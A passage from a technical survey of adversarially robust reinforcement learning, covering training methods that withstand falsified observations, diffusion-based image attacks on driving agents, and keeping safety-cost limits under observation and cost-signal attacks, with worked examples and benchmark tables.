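On the machine with R = 0.1, the robust values in Cool are 10.055 for fast and 9.950 for slow. Fast's lead over slow grows from 0.053 to 0.105 because an unexpected move to Hot can lower the value of a slow step but not of a fast one, which leads to Hot anyway. Slow remains the best action in Hot. The robust policy is therefore the same as the ordinary optimal policy, and an adversary who falsifies the display can still reduce its value to −88.

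## Training neural networks to withstand falsified observations

Tables and explicit beliefs suit problems with few states. An agent that observes camera images or dozens of sensor readings needs a neural network, and a network can respond to a tiny, irrelevant change in its input with a completely different action. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish this weakness from a weakness in the policy itself. They demonstrate the latter on a small grid without a network, where an adversary that could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly made the optimal agent walk into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

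Most of the experiments use four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper (11 sensor readings), the two-legged Walker2d (17), HalfCheetah (17) and the four-legged Ant (111). The adversary may shift every normalised reading by up to an observation radius of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. In Atari games, the limit is usually 1/255 per pixel, which is a single step of brightness.

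### How a small average error leaves fragile choices everywhere

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and action a is better than action b by 1 in every state. A network has learned both values exactly, except in ten intervals, each 0.001 wide and centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, where it overestimates the value of b by 1.1. The average error in the value of b is only 0.011, and with accurate observations the agent picks the wrong action in 1% of states. But every state lies within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.05 can make the agent choose b everywhere. Narrower intervals would bring the average error arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the adversary's power.

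Such spikes are harder to notice when the state has more readings. If the state has d readings and the adversary can shift each by 0.05, a regular grid of spikes of the same width covers only 0.01^d of the states. For d = 11, as in Hopper, that is one state in 10²², so ordinary training data would almost certainly not include a state on a spike.

Limiting the largest error prevents this. If every value is off by less than 0.5, the error cannot eliminate a gap of 1, so the agent chooses action a whatever it observes. The training methods below therefore all search for the worst observation within the radius instead of relying on those that happen to occur.

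### Penalising changes of action

The simplest method adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever a permitted falsification would change the agent's action. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues derived one from their bound on the loss under attack, which grows with the change in the action probabilities. For deep Q-learning, let a be the action with the highest value at the true state s. The penalty is

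Σ_s max{ max_ŝ max_{b≠a} [Q(ŝ, b) − Q(ŝ, a)], −c },

where ŝ ranges over the permitted observations and c is a small positive margin. The penalty stops pushing once a leads every other action by at least c at all of them.

A PPO agent for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. The penalty is then

½ Σ_s max_ŝ ‖(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ‖².

If a falsified reading moves the mean of a single action by 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the term is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, so the total variation distance between the two action distributions is at most √(0.08/2) = 0.2. For DDPG, an actor-critic method that gives one definite action per observation, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two actions. A weight κ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

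The search for the worst observation ŝ accounts for most of the extra computation. Gradient ascent cannot start at the true state, because the change in action and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps, each of which requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The search may miss the worst observation, in which case it underestimates the penalty.

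Convex relaxation calculates a range for the output of each layer. For example, if a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x within 0.1 of 1 and y within 0.1 of 0, its output lies between 1.5 and 2.5. These ranges give an upper limit on how much the action can change, and calculating them takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary evaluation. The designer can also use them to certify that the adversary cannot change some actions.

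In the 2020 experiments, the penalty raised Hopper's return under the strongest of five attacks from 733 to 1,403. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 readings, it raised the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074 and the return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per robot task with each method, and most of the penalised agents were more robust than the others. In the Atari game Freeway, an attack reduced the score of ordinary deep Q-learning from 34 to 0, whereas an agent trained with convex relaxation scored 30 with or without the attack.

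When Zhang and colleagues tried the more obvious method of feeding the learner falsified observations at half of its training steps, its return on Hopper fell to 174 even without an attack. They generated the falsifications with an attack that searched for observations with a low estimated value. That is the wrong target, because the adversary gains when the agent takes a bad action in the true state, and an observation with a low estimated value need not cause one.

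The penalty also has a basic limit, because it treats all changes of action alike. On the two-state machine, with an adversary that can show either state, a strong enough penalty makes the agent behave the same way in Cool and Hot. The penalty doesn't favour running slow over running fast, so only the ordinary reward loss steers the agent away from the disastrous policy of always running fast. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that increasing κ eventually reduced the return without an attack to 1,436, and that no value of κ made agents as robust as those trained against a learned adversary.

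### Training against a learned adversary

Because the adversary faces an MDP of its own, Zhang and colleagues use a second reinforcement learner as the adversary and train the two in alternation:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Let the agent act on falsified observations, collect a batch of experience and update the agent with PPO.
2. Hold the agent fixed. The adversary sees the true state and proposes a shift, which the algorithm clips to the observation radius. The adversary receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed, and PPO updates it from a second batch.
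3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

If each round updates the agent and the adversary once, half of the interaction with the simulator goes into training the adversary. The agent's value estimates must use the falsified observations too, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results when the estimates used the true states.

The agent can also use information from earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues gave it a memory in the form of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps. The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across six kinds of attack. Each entry comes from the agent with the median robustness out of 21.

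| Training | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Ordinary PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 / 976 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Learned adversary with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 5,612 / 716 |
| Learned adversary with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory helps little if the agent was trained without an adversary, presumably because nothing in its training rewarded it for treating observations as possibly false. Training on the Ant task also requires the penalty. Each Ant observation contains 111 readings, so an adversary can combine small shifts in a huge number of ways, and training against one learned adversary exposes the agent to only some of them.

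Random falsification is a poor substitute for an adversary during training. *Admissable* (2026) studied the related problem of missing readings on Hopper, Walker and Ant. Agents trained with randomly missing readings seemed prepared for many failures, but in Ant, an adversary that chose which reading to remove still caused a catastrophic drop in performance. Training against such an adversary gave better worst-case returns in all three tasks, and the advantage grew with the number of readings.

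Training with a learned adversary, memory and a penalty is still a standard baseline. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, keeps the radii and the 100-step history for the robots. It uses a penalty weight of 0.3 on Hopper and Walker2d and 0.03 on HalfCheetah. On CarRacing, where the agent observes images, it updates the adversary four times per round instead of once.

### Reducing the largest Bellman error

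The third method changes what the learner minimises. A learner cannot measure its distance from Q*, which it does not know, but it can estimate the Bellman error TQ − Q. If this error is at most b in every entry, the contraction property gives

‖Q − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖ + ‖TQ − TQ*‖ ≤ b + γ‖Q − Q*‖,

so no value is off by more than b/(1 − γ). On the machine, a largest Bellman error below 0.0026 therefore guarantees the right choice in Cool, and one below 0.547 the right choice in Hot. A small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that in some MDPs it can go together with a large error in individual values.

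Their method, CAR-DQN, minimises

Σ_i w_i max_ŝ | r_i + γ max_a′ Q̄(s′_i, a′) − Q(ŝ, a_i) |,

where i runs over a batch of stored transitions and Q̄ is the target network. The weight w_i is proportional to e^(error_i/h), so samples with large errors count for more. With h = 1, three samples with errors of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 4%, 11% and 84%. As h approaches zero, only the largest error counts, and a very large h gives all samples equal weight.

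This loss uses the target for the true state because the simulator cannot provide the outcome that would have occurred in ŝ. The network therefore learns to assign the true state's value to every observation within the radius. This is nearly right where values change slowly, and Li and colleagues bound the resulting discrepancy by a multiple of the radius in smooth environments. At the edge of a cliff, the loss would smooth over a difference that the agent needs to detect.

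On the Atari game RoadRunner, Li and colleagues separated the effects of the two maxima:

| Loss | No attack | Ten-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average Bellman error at the true observation | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst observation for each sample, equal weights | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Worst observation, weights with h = 1 | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst observation, largest error in the batch only | 25,160 | 24,540 |

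Searching within the observation radius provides most of the protection. The weights improve the result further, but using only the largest error leaves most of the batch unused. Values of h between 0.5 and 10 worked about equally well.

Training took about 14 hours per game, compared with 27 for the penalty on action changes. RADIAL, which keeps the value ranges of different actions from overlapping, took 12 hours, and WocaR, which learns an estimate of the worst-case value, took 20. All four methods started from a network with six million steps of ordinary training and ran for another 4.5 million. The radius grew gradually from zero to 1/255 over the first four million of these additional steps.

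The protection weakens beyond the radius used in training. With convex relaxation, CAR-DQN scored about 49,000 on RoadRunner at a radius of 1/255 but 15,592 at 5/255, where RADIAL scored 23,248. Replacing convex relaxation with a gradient search reduced CAR-DQN's score at 5/255 to 2,574.

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the idea to PPO with CAR-PPO, which evaluates the PPO objective at the worst observation for each sample and gives the worst samples more weight. A run took about two hours for three of the robots and nine hours for Ant. The choice of h mattered much more than in Atari. On Walker2d with a gradient search, the return under the strongest attack was 4,303 for h = 100, but 1,098 for h = 10 and 1,362 for h = 1,000.

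### Inferring the true state

A network trained in any of these ways still acts on the false observation. Another approach is to estimate the true state first. An LSTM can do so implicitly, but Belaire and colleagues build an explicit estimate into the training objective. For each observation ŝ, their method constructs a belief b over the states within the radius, taking into account how an adversary might have produced ŝ. It then estimates how much reward the agent loses because the true state may differ from ŝ:

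δ(ŝ) = r(ŝ, a) − Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ E[δ(ŝ′)].

During training, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of δ from the advantage, so the agent avoids actions whose reward depends heavily on the observation being true. Suppose the machine's display shows Cool and the belief gives Hot a probability of one in six. Running fast would earn 2 if the display were right, but its expected reward under the belief is (5/6) × 2 − (1/6) × 10 = 0. The immediate shortfall is 2 for running fast and 1/6 for running slow, so the penalty favours running slow.

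This method needs no second learner. Belaire and colleagues note that a leading learned-adversary method needs two million training frames on HalfCheetah, and that WocaR, which like theirs trains no adversary, needs less than 40% as many. However, their guarantee is weak, because it only places δ within γKΞ/(1 − γ) of the true loss, where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ limits how far the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. At γ = 0.9 and Ξ = 0.1 this margin is 0.9K, almost as large as the largest possible loss if rewards are between 0 and 1.

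Some defences for image observations use a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these defences. DMBP reconstructs the true state from the recent history of falsified observations and passes it to an existing policy. DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with the worst-case policy that Sun and Zheng proposed. Both used a history of four steps. These defences can protect an agent without changing how it learns from rewards, but they must run the diffusion model at every decision.

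The defences work well against small changes to pixels, even at a radius of 15/255. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 29 at this radius under three kinds of attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent under no attack.

### The measured conflict between return and robustness

In theory, an agent can be robust without losing any return, but Li and colleagues measured a large loss in December 2025 when they trained agents against the strongest adversary. They attribute this loss to the training process rather than to the robust policy it is meant to reach.

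A numerical example shows how training on the worst-case return could get stuck. Suppose one robust policy has a return of 1 and another has a return of 3, with or without an attack. The policies between them have a return of 2 without an attack, but 0 under the worst attack. Ordinary training can climb steadily from 1 to 3. Training on the worst-case return would first have to go down from 1 to 0, which a gradient method never does, so it stays at 1. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

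BARPO trains against a weaker adversary, which picks the observation that changes the action probabilities most, as in the penalty method, rather than the one that minimises the agent's return. If all permitted observations share the same best action, the best policy is the same however strong the adversary is, but training against a weaker one has fewer poor solutions to get stuck in. Compared with training against the strongest adversary, this change raised the return without an attack by 75% to 156% and the return under the worst attack by 4% to 209%. The full method, BAR-PPO, also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective.

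Each entry in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under attack. The first five rows come from Li and colleagues' two 2025 papers, which used the same six attacks and reported results for the median of 17 agents. The sixth row repeats the best combination from Zhang and colleagues (2021) and adds its results for the other two robots. The last row comes from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), whose method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored transitions.

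| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Penalty on action changes | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
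| CAR-PPO with gradient search | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty (2021) | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Robust SAC | – | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | – |

BAR-PPO recovers most of the performance lost to the strongest adversary, which supports the explanation that training gets stuck. But CAR-PPO, from the same group, has a higher worst-case return on all four tasks. With a noisy gradient search, CAR-PPO reached a worst-case return of 1,990 on Hopper, the highest among these methods.

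If the same policy were optimal for both robustness and return, and training had found it, an attack would not reduce the return. The worst attack reduces CAR-PPO's return by 4% on HalfCheetah, 10% on Walker2d, 38% on Ant and 55% on Hopper. BAR-PPO loses between 34% and 64%. These losses could mean that training has not found the optimal policy, or that the best action for some permitted observations differs from the best action for the true state.

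The claim that robust training does not lower an agent's return when there is no attack also depends on the baseline. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO matches the ordinary agent it is compared with at about 5,050, but the ordinary agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments scored 7,117. Their robust agent scored 6,157 without an attack, which is 13% lower than their ordinary agent but still higher than CAR-PPO.

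Progress since 2021 is less clear than the separate papers suggest. Both of Li and colleagues' 2025 papers omit the method that combines a learned adversary, memory and a penalty from their main comparisons. That method's published worst-case return is higher than CAR-PPO's on Ant and almost equal on HalfCheetah. The attacks and training runs differ, so small differences between the last two rows and the others mean little. Robust SAC has a large lead on Walker2d and needed only 1.5 million steps of experience.

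### When the adversary changes what the image shows

Noise within a radius of 1/255, or even 15/255, leaves the content of an image intact, so a pedestrian remains visible. Sun and colleagues built SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model to change the content. The model generates a plausible next image from the recent history. At each denoising step, the attack nudges the image towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second network, trained on normal images, keeps the result realistic.

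One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false image on the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crosswalk and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. SHIFT-I bases each image on the false ones the agent has already seen, so it can gradually show a drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. The table shows average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. Without an attack, ordinary deep Q-learning scored 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

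| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving, SHIFT-O | Driving, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Penalty on action changes | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Robust training helped somewhat on Freeway, but in the driving simulator all three agents trained for robustness to small changes scored lower than the ordinary agent. The results don't include these agents' scores without an attack, so some of the shortfall may not be due to the falsified images.

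SHIFT changes the agent's action more often than pixel attacks do. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, pixel attacks with a radius of 15/255 changed the action at 3% to 10% of steps, while SHIFT-O changed it at 23% and SHIFT-I at 51%. An anomaly detector also rated SHIFT's generated images as more normal than images with noise of just 1/255.

Defences built for small changes to observations fail when an adversary can make one state look exactly like another, and better optimisation cannot fix this. For example, a driving agent should brake when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and drive on when it is empty. If the adversary shows the agent a perfect image of an empty crosswalk while a pedestrian is there, driving on is the correct choice for what the agent observed. The theory that reconciles robustness with return assumes that this attack does not occur.

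Past observations help detect SHIFT-O, because a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames is suspicious. The two diffusion-based defences perform best against it in the driving simulator. SHIFT-I avoids such inconsistencies, but its images drift far from the true scene, and a single true observation would expose it. Sun and colleagues found no attack that changes the meaning of the image, fits the observed history and stays close to the true scene.

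The adversary also needs to know the agent's policy and defences and the true state at every step, and needs an untampered copy of the environment to train the diffusion model. SHIFT-I was often just as effective when it attacked only a quarter of the steps, but the agent still saw generated images instead of true observations between attacks.

### Choosing a method and recognising failed training

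The choice depends mainly on what the agent observes and how the adversary can change it. Where a method has several variants, the evidence favours these starting points:

| Observations and threat | Starting point | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, few actions, pixel changes near 1/255 | CAR-DQN with convex relaxation | About 14 hours per game after ordinary training | Protection fades at larger radii, where RADIAL may do better |
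| Ten to twenty sensor readings, small shifts | CAR-PPO, or robust SAC if experience is expensive | About two hours per CAR-PPO run, with several runs to tune h | Results vary greatly with the settings and the task |
| A hundred or more readings, small shifts | Learned adversary, memory and penalty | A second learner and twice the interaction per round | The penalty weight needs tuning for each task |
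| Readings that may disappear | An adversary that chooses which reading to remove | Search for the most harmful removal | Does not cover false values |
| An existing image policy that the designer cannot retrain | DMBP | A diffusion model at every decision | Fails when the image content changes |
| Images whose content the adversary can rewrite | A second sensor or occasional trusted observations | Extra hardware | None of the tested defences kept the normal score |

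For the small-shift methods, the designer should widen the radius gradually. Li and colleagues did so over the first three quarters of training on the robots. The designer should also train several agents with different random seeds, because one good run proves little. Several patterns indicate that training has failed:

- **The returns with and without an attack are close together, but both are low.** On HalfCheetah, training against the strongest adversary limited the loss under attack to 24%, but only because the agent earned just 1,412 in the first place.
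- **The return without an attack falls as training continues.** Li and colleagues saw this with the penalty and WocaR on the Atari game BankHeist, and with RADIAL on RoadRunner. They attribute it to robustness terms that pull against the ordinary loss.
- **The training loss keeps falling while the agent becomes easier to attack.** In CAR-DQN, this can happen once the loss is smaller than the error from using the true state's target for nearby observations.
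- **The agent resists most attacks and collapses under one.** In the 2025 SAC study, a robust PPO agent on Walker2d kept a return of at least 3,967 under six attacks, but adversaries trained with SAC reduced it to below 300.

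## Keeping safety limits under interference

Robust training preserves an agent's return, but a high return doesn't show that the agent is safe. A fast delivery robot that hits a pedestrian once a month may get a higher return than a slow one that hits nobody. Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward only sets how much extra speed makes up for an injury. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, treat safety separately from return. They argue that attacks are rare and that during one, a designer cares far more about avoiding a crash than about efficiency. They also define safety by the true state of the system, because nobody can state "no collision" as a property of raw pixels.

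### A separate cost and a limit

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a nonnegative cost c(s, a), which the agent receives alongside the reward, and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward V_r among those whose expected discounted cost V_c is at most d. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it.

On the machine, let each fast step in Hot have a cost of 1. The reward of −10 for that step combined output with damage, so suppose the output is worth 2, as in Cool, and the other −12 was a penalty for wear. Without the penalty, an agent with no limit on cost always runs fast and earns 20. Starting from Cool, its cost is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, because the first fast step is in Cool and incurs no cost.

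The usual way to enforce the limit is to put a penalty back but let the learner adjust its size, λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. The learner solves

min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π V_r − λ(V_c − d).

It keeps two value estimates, one for the reward and one for the cost, and repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy for the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Estimate V_c from fresh experience.
3. Raise λ if V_c is above d, and lower it, but not below zero, if V_c is below d.

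At λ = 12 the agent faces the original machine, since 2 − 12 = −10. The best policy changes at λ = 1.05, where running fast everywhere and running fast only in Cool are equally good. If the cost limit is 1, the best policy always runs fast in Cool and runs fast in Hot 19% of the time. It earns 11.58 and meets the limit exactly.

### Why the best safe policy is fragile

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy within the safety limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit. If tempting policies exist, the best safe policy uses up the whole limit, because an agent with some allowance left could raise its return by choosing at random, at the start of each run, whether to follow a tempting policy, and doing so only occasionally. On the machine, an agent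 that runs fast only in Cool has a cost of 0. If it runs fast everywhere in one run out of nine, it reaches a cost of 1 and a return of 11.58.

An adversary therefore has to raise the cost only slightly to push the best policy over its limit. It can also do this without knowing the costs, by raising the agent's return above that of the best safe policy, since any policy with a higher return must break the limit. An alarm triggered by falling returns would not detect this attack. The table shows the effect of a display that always reads Cool, for runs that start in Cool.

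| Policy | Return, true display | Cost, true display | Return, always Cool | Cost, always Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with a limit of 1 | 11.58 | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Fast in Cool, slow in Hot | 10.53 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| Always slow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The policy in the second row is optimal for the original machine. On that machine, the same attack reduces its return to −88, so the operator would notice. The cost is 9 in both cases.

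### Experiments with simulated robots

Liu and colleagues attacked agents trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO. At each step, one adversary chooses the observation, within a set radius of the true one, that leads the agent to the action with the highest estimated reward value in the true state. A second adversary does the same with the cost value. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The radius is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged Ant. Each entry gives the return, then the cost.

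| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, reward-raising attack | Penalty on action changes, same attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 567 / 12 | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 264 / 43 | 226 / 0 | 242 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 724 / 123 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 |
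| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 469 / 94 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 84 / 20 | 358 / 0.5 | 364 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 247 / 82 | 123 / 0.5 | 129 / 3.0 |

The attack raised the ordinary agent's return in four of the six tasks but sharply lowered it in the other two, so the attack isn't always hard to notice. The car's result in Run also shows that an agent with a low average cost may still be close to the limit. The car's return rose by only 11% while its cost went from 0.2 to 184, presumably because it had learned to drive just below the speed limit.

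Attacks designed for ordinary agents can fail to reveal this danger. One such attack, which changed the agent's action as much as possible, often reduced the return without raising the safety cost much, because a robot that performs badly may never get near the unsafe region. In the Car-Circle task, this attack did less harm than random noise.

In Liu and colleagues' adversarial training, the adversary falsifies the observations while the agent collects experience, and the cost limit applies to the agent's behavior under attack. The agents in the table trained against the reward-raising adversary, and their cost under the cost-raising attack stayed between 0.02 and 6.8. Without an attack, they received 11% to 49% less reward than the ordinary agents. In theory, an agent that meets its limit against the strongest cost-raising adversary meets it against every adversary with the same radius.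 The adversary in the experiments only approximates the strongest one, because it relies on learned value estimates.

### Later attacks and defences

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, do without a separate adversary when they estimate the worst-case cost. They learn a cost value that satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the actions that some permitted observation of s′ would induce. They apply the limit to this value and add two constraints that make the sequence of rewards harder for an adversary to exploit. They tested the method on falsifications that change gradually from one step to the next and can grow over time. Under this attack, their agent had a cost of 3.8 in Ball-Circle and 1.6 in Ball-Run, compared with 25 and 29 for adversarial training against the cost-raising adversary. But under the cost-raising attack itself,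 adversarial training had the lower cost in all four of their tasks. Each method did best against the attack it was built for.

Keeping the agent's network secret gives limited protection. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the adversary 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment. The adversary used these to learn a substitute for the agent's policy, a model of the dynamics and a score for how much a state differs from the safe recordings. It then searched for falsified observations that would lead the substitute to high-scoring states, and showed them to the real agent. In a driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different safe agent.

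Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under attack, 0 of 20 without an attack, and 0 of 5 with random noise of the same size. The adversary altered the encoded camera image inside the computer, so the test doesn't show that spoofing the camera would have the same effect.

The ranking of defences also changed. At a radius of 0.10, two to four times the radius Liu and colleagues used, adversarially trained agents had costs of 65 to 67 in Car-Circle, compared with 97 for the ordinary agent. In Drone-Run, their costs were 108 and 210, worse than the ordinary agent's 66. The best agent with a penalty on action changes had costs of 0.8 in Car-Circle and 0 in Drone-Run. But penalised agents could lose much of their return even without an attack. In Drone-Run, one had a return of 553 instead of 1,137. Fan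 and colleagues tested only one agent per method and task, but their results are another reason not to rely on protection beyond the training radius.

Total cost can also be misleading. In Drone-Circle, a larger radius nearly tripled the cost per step, from 0.09 to 0.26, but also raised the share of runs that ended early from 4% to 94%. The total cost per run eventually fell because the drone did not fly long enough to accumulate more.

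When several agents share a safety limit, the others can compensate for one that receives false observations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) presents an attack that accounts for this. The adversary chooses joint actions for the deceived agents that keep the safety cost high even after the other agents make their best small correction, then searches for observations that induce those actions. The attack caused higher costs than earlier attacks and preserved the team's reward. The paper's upper bound on the added cost grows with the square of the number of deceived agents but linearly with the perturbation radius, which limits how far each observation can be changed. Protecting more agents' sensors may therefore matter more than making each sensor slightly more accurate.

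### When the cost signal is false

An adversary can also act during training, when the agent learns which actions count against its safety limits. As with rewards, the adversary can falsify the safety signal itself or the state from which the agent computes that signal.

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, but adding the same amount to every cost can change the policy, because the agent compares the total cost with a fixed limit. If an adversary lowers every cost by Δ, each policy's total cost appears lower by Δ/(1 − γ), which has the same effect as raising the limit by that amount. With γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.1 and a limit of 1, the machine's agent learns a policy with a true cost of 2. If a check rejected negative costs, the adversary could only lower the cost of a fast step in Hot from 1 to 0.9, and the true cost would rise to only 1.11.

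Deleting cost reports is a cruder attack. If the adversary deletes a random half of them, the agent again ends up with a true cost of 2. If it deletes all of them, λ falls to zero, and the agent runs fast everywhere at a true cost of 9 and records no violations. A limit of zero withstands partial deletion, since any report that gets through still counts as a violation. If the adversary instead adds more than 0.1 to every cost, no policy appears to meet the limit of 1, so λ grows without bound and the reward loses its influence.

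*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds both the regret and the total violation at order √T + C, where C is the total corruption over T episodes. Wei and colleagues reached the same rate for regret without a cost limit. Safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones in the total violation, because avoiding one crash doesn't undo another. If C is proportional to T, an earlier impossibility result rules out keeping both quantities small.

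Stradi and colleagues treat the changed costs as real and measure violation against them. The bound on violation has the same order if the adversary instead falsifies a fixed true cost, because falsifying a cost by some amount hides at most that amount of violation. Their learner estimates both cost and reward optimistically when it is uncertain about an action, so it will break the limit while it learns.

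Estimated costs can also be too low without an adversary, for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates values. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this by adding a cost based on a memory of past experience. Adding a constant instead worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3.

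### A margin below the limit

The simplest protection is to train the agent to a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose the real limit is 1 and the machine's display wrongly shows Cool on a random 5% of the steps in Hot. The cost of the best policy for a limit of 1 rises to 1.24, while an agent trained to a limit of 0 has a cost of 0.24. The agent trained to 0 stays within the real limit until the display is wrong on 19% of the steps in Hot.

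Liu and colleagues' theory gives a possible size for the margin. Suppose a change of size x in the observation moves the agent's action probabilities by at most Lx in total variation distance. Then an adversary with radius ρ can raise the cost of a policy that meets its limit to at most

d + 2Lρc_max [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLρ/(1 − γ)²] [p + γ/(1 − γ)],

where c_max is the largest cost of a step and p is the largest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. If Lρ = 0.01, c_max = 1, p = 1 and γ = 0.9, the margin has to be 2.72. The bound is very cautious. Showing Cool on 1% of the steps in Hot also changes the action probabilities by 0.01, and raises the cost of the agent trained to a limit of 0 by just 0.05. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives 992, although no policy can cost more than 100. In practice, the designer has to size the margin by testing.

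A margin may be easier to judge in the physical system than in the expected cost. Fan and colleagues found that cars trained with FOCOPS, another safe learning method, drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794 in Car-Run instead of 853. They incurred no cost at radii up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary agent.

The margin does not depend on observations during use, but the agent's actions do. The margin therefore fails as soon as the falsification exceeds what the designer allowed for. For example, if the display always shows Cool, the agent trained to a limit of 0 has the same cost of 9 as the others.

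### A filter that overrides unsafe actions

An action filter sits between the agent and the system and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. One common rule lets the distance to a boundary shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. With a fraction of 20%, a drone 1 m from a fence may move at most 0.2 m closer in one step. This rule needs the drone's position, which usually comes from the same sensors the agent uses.

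Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, flew a drone in a square that extended 3 m from the centre in each direction. In one attack, they scaled a position reading to a quarter of its true value. At 2.8 m from the centre, the reading would be 0.7 m, so an ordinary filter would compute a distance of 2.3 m to the boundary instead of 0.2 m. The drone left the square in this attack, and also when they fixed the reading at 2.5 m or shifted it by 1.5 m. In a simulation with a larger square, the filter's buffer absorbed a shift of 0.5 m.

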